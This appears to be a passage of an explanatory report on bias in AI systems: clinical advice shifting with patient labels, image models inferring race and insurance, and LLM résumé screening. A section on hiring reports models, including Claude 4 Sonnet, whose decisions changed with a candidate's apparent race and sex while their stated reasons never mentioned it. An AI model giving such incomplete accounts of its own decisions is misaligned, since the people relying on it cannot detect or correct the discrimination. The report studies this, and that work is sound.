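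To study how models treat their users, Haq and Saldías asked two open models to finish sentences from Wikipedia and compared the results with the original text. When the user said he was Black, the models refused more often and their answers were less like the original. When the request was in African American English, the models almost never refused, and their answers were slightly closer to the original than with standard English, but more negative about the people and groups they described. However, the dialect requests all used the same sentence of African American English, written for the experiment with a language model's help, and the test did not ask the models to judge the user.

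Hireability ratings are closer to real decisions than lists of adjectives, but Törnberg's models rated invented people. An employer could run a better test on its own past applications. It could have speakers of both dialects rewrite the cover letters without changing their content, put both versions through its screening model, and count how many applicants get an interview with only one version.

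## Clinical advice that changes with a patient's income or sexual orientation

Doctors and patients also ask language models for medical advice, and a medical note may state that the patient is gay, homeless or rich. In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York reported in *Nature Medicine* that nine language models changed their advice when only such a label changed, even if it had no bearing on the patient's complaint. The label gave the models the trait directly, whereas a dialect or zip code only hints at it.

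### One patient in 32 versions

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the researchers presented each of 1,000 emergency department cases in 32 versions with identical clinical details and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Half of the cases came from real patients and half were synthetic, according to TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare*. Thirty-one versions of each case carried a label, such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income", and the control carried none.

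*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) describes the questions used in an earlier, smaller version of the study. The models were asked whether the case was urgent and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. They also had to choose one of four levels of testing, from none to advanced imaging such as a CT or MRI scan, and one of four levels of treatment, from outpatient care to intensive care.

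Comparing 31 labels with the control on four questions in nine models requires 1,116 comparisons. If the labels had no effect, about 56 comparisons would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Researchers who make many comparisons correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each one. According to the abstract of the *Nature Medicine* article, the main differences remained significant after this correction.

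The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled high-income, and more often advised no further testing for those labelled low-income. They more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer, intersex or asexual). The largest effects were in mental health assessments, which the models recommended for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated.

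That last figure compares the models with doctors' judgement, though some accounts wrongly present it as a comparison with other patients. Suppose doctors would order an assessment for 10 of 100 patients, and a model recommends one for 40 of them when the note has no label and for 65 when the note labels them bisexual. The model's rate for labelled patients is then 6.5 times the doctors' rate, but the label explains only the rise from 40 to 65, because the model already recommends too many assessments without it.

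The effects on urgency were much smaller. In the 2024 version of the study, which had half as many cases, the labels "Black", "unhoused", "Native American" and "transgender" raised the average urgency by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two extra urgent ratings per 100 patients.

### When the trait is in the note

Deleting the characteristic should work better here than it did for the zip-code lender, which still had a wide gap afterward. If a note about a broken wrist says that the patient is bisexual, and nothing else in the note suggests this, deleting the word removes its influence. A paired test also finds this kind of bias easily, though it would have missed the bias in the hospital algorithm that used cost as a measure of illness.

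Income isn't usually considered a protected characteristic in the United States, but it correlates with race. A model that recommends fewer scans for poor patients will therefore tend to recommend fewer for Black and Hispanic patients too, even if it makes no use of race.

A patient's sexual orientation sometimes matters medically, so doctors can't delete every mention of it. In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) worked with specialists to write 38 prompts, covering cases where it matters and cases where it doesn't. For example, a man who has sex with men may need particular screening tests, but his orientation is irrelevant if he has had a runny nose and a cough for two days. Wrongly assuming that orientation matters can also lead to too little care. Lesbian women need cervical screening like other women, but some clinicians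 have believed they don't.

Medically trained reviewers then judged the answers of four models. Depending on the model, they found 43–62% of answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 47–65% when it didn't. The most common problem was factual error. Inappropriate answers were about equally frequent in both cases, but the reviewers saw more severe bias in the answers that concerned LGBTQIA+ patients.

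Chang and colleagues also criticize earlier studies, including the one in *Nature Medicine*, for putting the label at the start of the case, as in "a 45-year-old lesbian patient". Doctors rarely do this unless they think the label is relevant, and language models tend to build their answers around whatever comes first. The effect may therefore be smaller with ordinary notes, which might mention orientation later or not at all.

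### Newer models and other complaints

OpenAI's GPT-5 did no better than its predecessor, GPT-4o. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 patient labels and a control. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, while GPT-4o had done so in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups. For patients with those labels, GPT-5's screening recommendation therefore did not depend on the clinical details.

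The effect was smaller in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten models on 100 invented cases of stomach and bowel complaints. The odds that the models recommended a mental health assessment were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for the control, 1.48 times for unemployed patients and 1.63 times for Black homeless patients. If the control rate were 30%, an odds ratio of 1.49 would raise it to 39%. These results remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings reported as significant.

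Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, which tested twelve models and repeated every prompt ten times. The models referred homeless patients for mental health care 7.7 percentage points less often than the control, and Black transgender women 12.2 points less often. They also recommended brain scans 4 points more often for low-income patients, who had received fewer tests in the emergency study.

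It is unclear why the direction changed, because the complaints, questions and models all differed between the studies. A hospital can't cancel the bias by making its model generally more cautious about mental health referrals for homeless patients, since that would widen the gap for dizziness. Giving the model clearer diagnostic details may help more, since the differences were largest in diagnostically ambiguous cases and shrank when the case description included such details. Instructions to the model also help, but only in part. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced the bias in 67% of cases with GPT-4o.

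Omar co-wrote all these follow-up studies, and they share most of their method, so they are not fully independent confirmation. A separate team, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on 19 cases in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*. Income made no significant difference to recommendations for advanced imaging. But the models suggested sending patients to another hospital 4.5 points more often if they had no insurance and 0.8 points more often if they had a low income. Most of the insurance effect came from Qwen.

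Liu and colleagues suggest that these referrals may be refusals to treat people who might not pay, which they say reflects economic realities in Chinese health care. GPT-4, by contrast, had tended to refer patients to specialist or higher-level hospitals. The same recommendation can mean better care in one country and rejection in another, so counting referrals doesn't show which one patients are getting.

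### Weaker evidence on race and sex

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found no sign that language models give Black patients less treatment for pain than white patients. Doctors in the United States have long done so, and a model trained on medical text might be expected to do the same. The study's larger experiment covered 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and indicated race and sex either by a label or by a name. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction. The models' pain ratings differed between groups by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

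The result is less certain for opioids, because a smaller experiment in the same study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended them. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One model configuration recommended the high opioid dose for a white man in 6% of its answers, while another recommended it for the same man in 93%.

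Young and Matthews also stress that a language model may change its answer to an unchanged prompt. *Instability Floors* (2026) measured this in models that take several steps to handle a medical case, and found that repeated runs disagreed in 2.5% to 23.7% of pairs, depending on the model. Suppose 10 of 100 answers change when the note is rerun unchanged, and 12 change when a label is added. An auditor who counted only the changes after adding the label would attribute all 12 to it. But random changes go in both directions, so they largely cancel out when averaged over hundreds of cases, and they can't explain why GPT-5 referred every patient with certain labels.

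The pain study did not test income, housing or sexual orientation, so it doesn't contradict the findings on those traits. An audit of emergency triage that Young and Matthews cite suggests that results depend on which traits are tested. It compared models' priorities with patients' outcomes and found that mentioning homelessness, substance use or psychiatric history led to harmful changes, while mentioning race, language or insurance did not.

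### Real differences in risk

Some differences in advice could be justified. Depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ people than in the general population, and a good doctor may take that into account. But the difference in advice has to match the difference in risk. If a group had twice the usual rate of depression, it might be reasonable to refer its members twice as often, but not to refer all of them, especially when the note already describes the patient's symptoms.

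It can be hard to tell whether a model's judgments about childhood obesity reflect knowledge or stereotype. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese, all else being equal. When one child was from a low-income household and the other from a high-income one, the models chose the poorer child in 40 of 42 decisions.

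This is defensible as a statement about populations, because low income is a well-established risk factor for childhood obesity. But much of the link comes from differences in food, exercise and access to care. If those really are equal, a doctor should learn much less from a family's income. A parent who reads the answer may also take it as a fact about their own child. The models were less consistent about where the children lived. Western models mostly named the rural child and Chinese models the urban one, even though all received the same English prompts. This suggests that the answers partly reflect where the training text came from.

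The case for a real difference in medical need is weaker for emergency department scans, because a richer patient with the same symptoms and examination results doesn't need a CT scan more than a poorer one. A doctor might reasonably discuss the cost with a patient who can't afford a scan, but should first decide what the patient needs. A model that recommends no test, without mentioning cost, gives the patient no chance to discuss payment.

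### How too much care does harm

Extra care may help a patient whom doctors would otherwise neglect, but it can also harm patients. A CT scan exposes the patient to radiation and may reveal a harmless abnormality that leads to a biopsy. Invasive procedures can cause bleeding or infection. If doctors had followed the recommendations, the extra scans might have harmed high-income patients, and poorer patients who needed scans would have been harmed by not getting them. To find out which error is more common, researchers have to compare each recommendation with what the patient needed, as well as with the recommendation for the other group.

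An unnecessary mental health referral can also delay the right diagnosis. If a gay man comes in with chest pain and the model suggests a psychological assessment, staff may be quicker to attribute the pain to anxiety. He may also reasonably conclude that the hospital regards his orientation as a symptom, which could lead him to avoid care in future. Chang and colleagues cite research in which 16% of LGBTQIA+ people reported discrimination in health care and 18% avoided care for fear of mistreatment.

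Needlessly urgent advice also affects other patients, because it takes up beds and staff time. People may well act on it. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch study of a medical app in which 60% of users told to seek more care than they needed intended to follow the advice.

### Whether a doctor would catch it

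A doctor who reviews the model's advice can reject a pointless referral, but may miss the bias because they see only one version of the patient. Human raters can't spot dialect bias in a single answer for the same reason. When two patients have the same abdominal pain, ordering a CT scan for the rich one and sending the poor one home may each look sensible. Liu and colleagues say it remains unclear whether clinicians can reliably detect such bias.

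The reviewing doctor may be biased too. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men. Wislocki et al. (2025) tested whether a history of trauma distracts from a patient's other conditions, and found that language models generally showed less of this bias than mental health professionals did. A biased model might still improve on the care some patients get now, but the experiments with labels can't show this unless they also give doctors the same cases.

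Many people now consult a model without a doctor. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, collected 960 of its answers and found no significant effect of race, sex or obstacles such as lack of insurance. The advice was not urgent enough in 17.0% of answers for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, but the data were compatible with anything from an 8-point gap against white patients to a 14-point gap against Black patients. The test did not cover sexual orientation.

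ChatGPT Health also did not send patients to the emergency department in 52% of its answers about clear emergencies. That figure comes from only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Even so, errors of this size may endanger more patients than the differences between groups.

None of these experiments shows harm to an actual patient, because the cases were invented or came from past records and nobody treated a patient based on the answers. Evidence from real use is scarce. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for studies published up to November 2025 on AI triage tools used by real patients in primary care. They found four, all of rule-based tools rather than language models. None measured harm to patients directly or compared the tool's safety between social groups, although three recorded traits such as age and sex. The Mount Sinai team plans to pilot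 models in hospitals, where researchers could follow what happens to patients after the advice.

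## Race and insurance status read from medical images

X-rays don't have the patient's race written on them, unlike the medical notes in the earlier experiments, where researchers wrote the patient's trait into the text. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that image models can identify race from X-rays very accurately, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. The researchers could not work out how the models did it.

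### Race in a chest X-ray

The researchers trained models on about 680,000 chest X-rays from three American sources that recorded patients' self-reported race. On X-rays of new patients from the same source, the best models identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On X-rays from a different source, the AUCs for Asian, Black and white patients ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Models also recognized race in chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

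The models might have recognized some other characteristic that differs between the groups, such as body size. To test this, the researchers tried to predict race from each such characteristic without the image.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.98 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, diseases and body size together | 0.65 at most |
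| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

The image models also recognized race well among patients of similar body size and those whose X-rays showed no disease. Black Americans have denser bones on average, so the researchers dimmed the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears. The AUC was still about 0.95, although some bone may have remained visible. Models trained on images from one hospital and one type of equipment could recognize race too.

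However, when the researchers trained a model on X-rays with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the table suggests, though selecting X-rays this way can also leave less training data.

No single region of the image explained the result either. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one of them left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A model given only one square from the top row still scored 0.87 or 0.88, while the middle square of the bottom row gave 0.60. A marker that hospital staff place in one corner of the image therefore can't be the main source of the result.

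### Why blurring doesn't remove it

Gichoya and colleagues also trained models on filtered X-rays. One filter removed fine detail and kept the broad shapes, and another did the reverse. Models trained on either kind of image could still recognize race, even though the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images from the second filter were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the models did better than chance.

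Information about race is therefore present in both the shapes and the texture, so removing one leaves the other. Similarly, the lender could delete any one of its 101 small facts without much effect. Blurring an X-ray would probably make it useless for diagnosis before it hid the patient's race.

Models trained on sharp images did worse on blurred ones, with their AUC falling to between 0.64 and 0.72. But a new model trained on degraded images could learn whatever signal remains.

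The finding may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but predicted race less accurately, and not reliably at other institutions. Its experiments suggest the models relied on known differences between the patient groups.

### Insurance type in a normal chest X-ray

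Models can also predict whether a patient has public or private health insurance, which in the United States is a marker of income. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, predicted insurance type with an AUC of 0.70. Their model may have done so by recognizing age, since most Americans become eligible for Medicare, a public programme, at 65.

Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, therefore included only patients under 65. They also excluded X-rays that showed disease or medical devices. This left 36,255 images from a Boston hospital and 6,261 from Stanford. The best of three models reached an AUC of 0.70 in Boston and 0.68 at Stanford. These scores are well above chance but far too low to establish any individual's insurance.

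Age, race and sex do not seem to explain the result. Models given only these three facts scored at most 0.59. An image model trained only on white patients scored 0.695 in Boston, almost the same as before, and 0.65 at Stanford, where there were far fewer training images. But the researchers grouped age into three broad bands, and an image model can estimate age more finely than that, so age may still contribute more than it did in the models without images.

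Chen and colleagues consider two explanations. Poor nutrition, chronic stress and limited access to care may leave slight traces in bones, blood vessels and soft tissue. Or patients with different insurance may go to different places for care, where staff use different machines or position patients differently. The researchers think location is not the full explanation, because the result was strong within a single Boston hospital. But an emergency ward and an outpatient clinic in the same hospital may also use different equipment. People under 65 usually qualify for Medicare through a disability, so some of the signal may reflect long-term illness rather than income.

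### Do models that encode race diagnose less fairly?

Neither study showed that a model gave anyone a worse diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues were responding to earlier research by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, which found that chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male ones. Recognizing race could be one way models come to make these errors.

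An image model converts an X-ray into a list of hundreds of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into a disease score. A model encodes race if someone can predict a patient's race from the list. Models often encode race without being trained to. Banerjee and colleagues took a model trained only to detect disease and used its list of numbers to predict which patients were Black, with an AUC of 0.86.

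In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that encode race, sex and age more strongly also have larger diagnostic gaps between groups. They trained many models on the Boston X-rays with different settings, then measured how well each model's internal numbers predicted these characteristics. For models that detect fluid around the lungs, the correlation between the encoding of race and the racial gap in missed cases was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. For models that detect collapsed lungs, the correlation between the encoding of sex and the gap in missed cases between the sexes was 0.59. The correlation between the encoding of age and the gap between age groups in patients wrongly classified as healthy was 0.82.

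These correlations suggest that models use the traits, but do not prove it. Some training settings might both strengthen the encoding and widen the gap, without either causing the other.

### Repairs that fail at a new hospital

Yang and colleagues then tried to remove the gaps. A standard model for detecting an enlarged heart had a miss rate that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80. Several training methods closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy. One method trains a second network to predict a trait such as age from the first model's internal values, and adjusts the first model to make those predictions fail. But models with smaller gaps in error rates often had larger gaps in calibration, the same kind of conflict as in the COMPAS dispute.

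The researchers next tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as reliably. In five of 16 combinations of disease and trait, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere.

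This can happen even to a model that has not been repaired. At Stanford, one model wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, because the new hospital's images and patients affected the two groups differently. Amsterdam's welfare model also lost its balance between groups when the city moved from old applications to new ones.

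On average, models chosen because they encoded the trait least had smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals than models chosen because they were fairest in Boston. This is some reason to reduce encoding, even though the source of the signal is unknown. There is less evidence for race than for age and sex, because only one of the five outside datasets recorded race.

Large gaps also appear in more general models trained on both images and text. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one on Spanish X-rays. The rate of missed diagnoses differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and between patients aged 18–40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45 of the 48.

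### Encoding a trait without using it

A model may encode race without using it in a diagnosis. Similarly, a radiologist can often tell from a chest X-ray whether the patient is a woman, but can find a broken rib without relying on this.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to separate the two by removing a trait from the internal numbers, a technique that researchers also apply to language models. Let X be a model's internal numbers for a set of X-rays, and X̃ the same numbers after subtracting everything that a linear formula can predict from the trait. For a trait with two values, this roughly means subtracting each group's average from the numbers of its members. The researchers then trained a new disease classifier on X̃ and calculated

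dependence = AUC(X) − AUC(X̃).

If the diagnosis relied on the removed information, its AUC should fall. The table gives averages for six models and ten findings in the Boston data.

| Trait | AUC for predicting the trait | AUC lost in diagnosis after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded heart failure less strongly than race, but removing the information about heart failure reduced accuracy about twelve times as much as removing the information about race. That makes medical sense, since heart failure causes changes, such as fluid in the lungs, that the models were meant to detect. Removing the information about race also barely narrowed the gap in AUC between the best-served and worst-served of four racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070.

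This is good evidence that race adds little to these models' accuracy, but weaker evidence that the models don't use it. The subtraction removes only simple, linear information, and a more flexible network could still predict race from what remained with an AUC of 0.91. The test is also weak evidence about errors at a cut-off. Subtracting a group's average moves all its members' scores by about the same amount, which barely changes their order. Within a group, AUC measures only that order, but the shift could change how many members exceed a cut-off. Kim and colleagues also kept the models' internal numbers fixed, whereas developers often continue training a model for its final task.

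Other tests can help show whether a model uses a trait it encodes. Brown and colleagues (*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*) varied how strongly a model encodes a trait and checked whether the diagnostic gap changed with it. If the gap widens as encoding increases, the model is probably using the trait. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, 2023) resampled the test patients so the racial groups were more alike in age and disease. Some gaps in error rates shrank, which suggests they came partly from differences between the patients rather than recognition of race.

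*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* examined a model that classifies cancer site from written pathology reports. The researchers removed the internal features that helped predict both race and cancer site. Accuracy for white, Black and Asian patients changed by at most 1.1 percentage points, so the model did not seem to depend on those features.

### Errors at a shared cut-off

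In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models and found no statistically significant racial gap in AUC within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. But when they applied one cut-off to everyone, the typical gap in false positives between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease in Boston, and six at Stanford.

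Fewer false alarms can come with more missed disease, so they do not necessarily mean better care. Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 13 of every 100 X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28 of every 100 from white patients. It detected 50 of every 100 diseased X-rays from Hispanic patients and 70 of every 100 from white patients. The detection rates are less certain than the false-alarm rates because fewer patients have each disease. No model showed a significant racial difference in detection within either hospital.

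A model could produce this pattern by scoring one group higher overall, without recognizing race. If a disease is more common in a group, or its members' X-rays look different for some other reason, more of the group's healthy members may score above the shared cut-off. The researchers also varied the data and methods used to train the image networks. The typical racial gap in false positives was 8.9 points with ordinary data, 9.6 with racially balanced data, and 9.3 with a network that had received no training before the researchers added a disease classifier. So collecting more balanced images would probably not have fixed these models.

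Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals check the cut-off for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test this as a fix. Separate cut-offs by race would require the hospital to know and use each patient's race. They might also need adjusting at every hospital, since the gap was twice as large in Boston as at Stanford.

The same study found gaps in false positives between insurance groups in 116 of the 117 models. When it compared patients in the same age band, only 18 of these gaps remained significant. Age may therefore account for most of the apparent insurance gap. This doesn't explain how Chen and colleagues could predict insurance among people under 65, but it is a reason not to assume that a model's ability to predict insurance causes unfair diagnoses.

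### Cancer slides

Image models can also recognize demographic traits in the tissue slides that pathologists use to diagnose cancer. Dark Daily, a trade publication, reports that researchers found accuracy gaps by race, sex or age in nearly 30% of diagnostic tasks. Harvard Medical School says its team tested four pathology models and developed a fix called FAIR-Path, which the team described in *Cell Reports Medicine* in December 2025.

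FAIR-Path uses contrastive learning, a method that trains a model to give similar internal numbers to slides of the same type and different numbers to slides of different types. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, it reduced disparities by 88.5% in the best case. Repairs for X-ray models failed to transfer, so a hospital would need to test FAIR-Path on its own patients.

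An April 2024 study from Mass General Brigham found that larger models partly reduced such gaps. None of this shows that patients received a wrong diagnosis because of their race. OECD's *AI Pathology Models Exhibit Demographic Bias in Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) classifies the bias as a plausible risk and notes no reported injuries.

### Finding a gap without finding the proxy

Nobody knows which parts of an X-ray reveal race, so a hospital can't remove them the way a lender can delete zip code from its data, even if other proxies remain there. Reviewing the model's work may not help either. Banerjee and colleagues warn that radiologists looking at the same images would be unable to tell if a model misclassified every Black patient.

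Someone with patients' recorded race and confirmed diagnoses could find such a failure by comparing error rates between racial groups, without knowing whether or how the model recognized race. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend that image datasets include patients' self-reported race where possible. Of the six chest X-ray datasets that Lotfinia and colleagues used, only two included it, both from American hospitals.

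## Hiring and loan decisions whose stated reasons leave out the characteristic

In experiments on hiring and lending, changing an applicant's race, sex or religion changed some of the language models' decisions, but the reasons the models gave seldom or never mentioned that characteristic. These results give employers and lenders little reason to expect that they can catch discrimination by reading a model's stated reasons.

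### Adding a company description and a quota

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen real résumés from people in information technology. They gave each model the same résumé with names and pronouns changed to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias. In a bare version of the test, the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points for all four open models (models anyone can download and run) that they tested.

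The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps grew to as much as 12 points. With text from Meta's careers page, the racial gap of one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

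The gap with Meta's text disappeared when the researchers asked the commercial models for brief reasoning before the answer, but returned when they added the quota to the prompt. An employer that tested its prompt without the quota would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe to use.

The bare test may also have hidden an existing preference, because high acceptance rates leave little room for a gap between groups, as in the 14-model name audit. The four open models accepted 86–95% of candidates in the bare test, compared with 40–83% in the realistic version.

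A college affiliation produced a gap even on résumés without names. The researchers added one line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni tech network of a particular college. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. Morehouse is also the college on Derek Mobley's résumé in the Workday case. Naming it helped candidates in this experiment, so a cue's effect on one system is a poor guide to its effect on another.

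It is unclear whether models released in 2026 behave the same way. Gao and colleagues found no significant gap by race or sex in GPT-5.4-mini, but their prompts resembled the bare test, in which older models had also looked fair. Nobody appears to have published results from the realistic test on 2026 models.

### Where the preference comes from

Meta's careers page includes passages about welcoming people from varied backgrounds, which might have prompted the models to favour Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

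The preference may come from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked 29 models from 2025 and earlier to choose between pairs of candidates for jobs in 177 occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status. Post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

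The researchers also compared ten models before and after post-training, a direct test that Gao and colleagues' explanation lacked. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large. This supports the idea that post-training pushes models toward Black candidates, but not the idea that they start out preferring white ones, because the models already slightly favored Black candidates before post-training.

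However, qualifications also had almost no effect on the earlier versions' decisions. Post-training made that effect three to five times as large, so much of the growth in the effects of race and sex may only reflect that the models had begun to respond to the résumé's contents.

Disability may fare worse because developers' training examples cover it less. In the one model family whose training data is fully public, safety examples that argued for a group's equality were 40% less common for disability than for race. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because there are only three characteristics to compare.

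### Opposite decisions, similar reasons

In the tests with significant gaps, Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasoning for any mention of race or gender, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can reason at length before it answers, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race and sex, but the reasoning never mentioned either.

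In one pair, the model evaluated the same résumé, which described about twenty years of mostly military IT work, under two different names. It recommended interviewing Tamika Williams because the core skills were transferable, but rejected Todd Baker because his lack of modern tech-company experience might keep him out of the top tier. Both answers listed the military background and the résumé's format as concerns. A recruiter who read only one of the answers would have no reason to suspect that the name had affected the decision.

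*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit a factor that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. The explanation for rejecting Todd Baker may be sound but incomplete. His military background may have counted against him, but it mattered less when the name was Tamika Williams.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers can still help people predict what the models will do in other cases. The paper also gives a counterexample, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and named occupation as the main reason. The explanation didn't mention race or marital status, but the prediction reversed when the researchers changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced. Both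 details changed at once, so the example can't show which one mattered. An explanation may well identify the main factors and still omit the one that changes a close decision.

The models were not necessarily hiding anything. Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model can screen a résumé without working through the problem in writing, so the reasons it writes may be a justification that played no part in the decision. Written reasoning may reflect how the model decides more accurately on harder tasks, where it needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer.

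### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

The instructions against bias had failed, so Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activity. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents each word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for the part of these numbers that differed with race and made it the same for everyone.

They began with invented decision scenarios, separate from the résumés, that differed in the person's race. For each layer they averaged the numbers for each group, giving r₁ and r₂. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry by how much it normally varies, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u along which the two groups differ. The midpoint between the groups along this direction is

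b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u).

When the model later processes a résumé, the edit replaces its numbers v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u.

Here v·u is the résumé's position along the race direction. If the two groups' average positions are 6 and 2, the midpoint is 4. The edit moves a résumé at 7 or at 1 to 4 and leaves everything unrelated to that direction unchanged. The researchers did this at every layer and for every word, and did the same for sex. In preliminary tests they tried moving all résumés to zero instead, but that left some models unable to give valid answers.

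After the edit, the gaps were usually under 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also narrowed the gaps caused by college affiliation, even though the researchers derived the race direction from texts that didn't involve these colleges. This is the best evidence that the models were responding to what the colleges suggested about race, not just to their prestige or region.

The edit mostly caused only small losses in general ability. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, fell by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.71 for Gemma-3 12B. Acceptance rates could change more. In the realistic test, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it, a rise of 13.5 points. Correcting bias cannot explain this whole rise, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes primarily to it. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal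 size moves the average by at most 6 points if both end up between their old rates, and by at most 12 if an equally large gap by sex is closed too. The edit must therefore also have made this model more lenient, and an employer would have to adjust for that.

An employer can apply this repair only if it can change the numbers inside the model, which anyone using a commercial model over the internet cannot do. The repair also covers only the characteristics someone has chosen to edit, in this case two racial groups and two sexes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that such editing does not guarantee fairness, because a characteristic can be entangled with information the task requires, and incomplete removal can create a false sense of protection.

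Asking the model to disregard the characteristic is easier but less effective. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested instructions to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they were unknown. Two models still favoured Black people. The instructions also made their answers less like those they gave when the prompt omitted race and gender.

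### Searching for factors nobody thought to test

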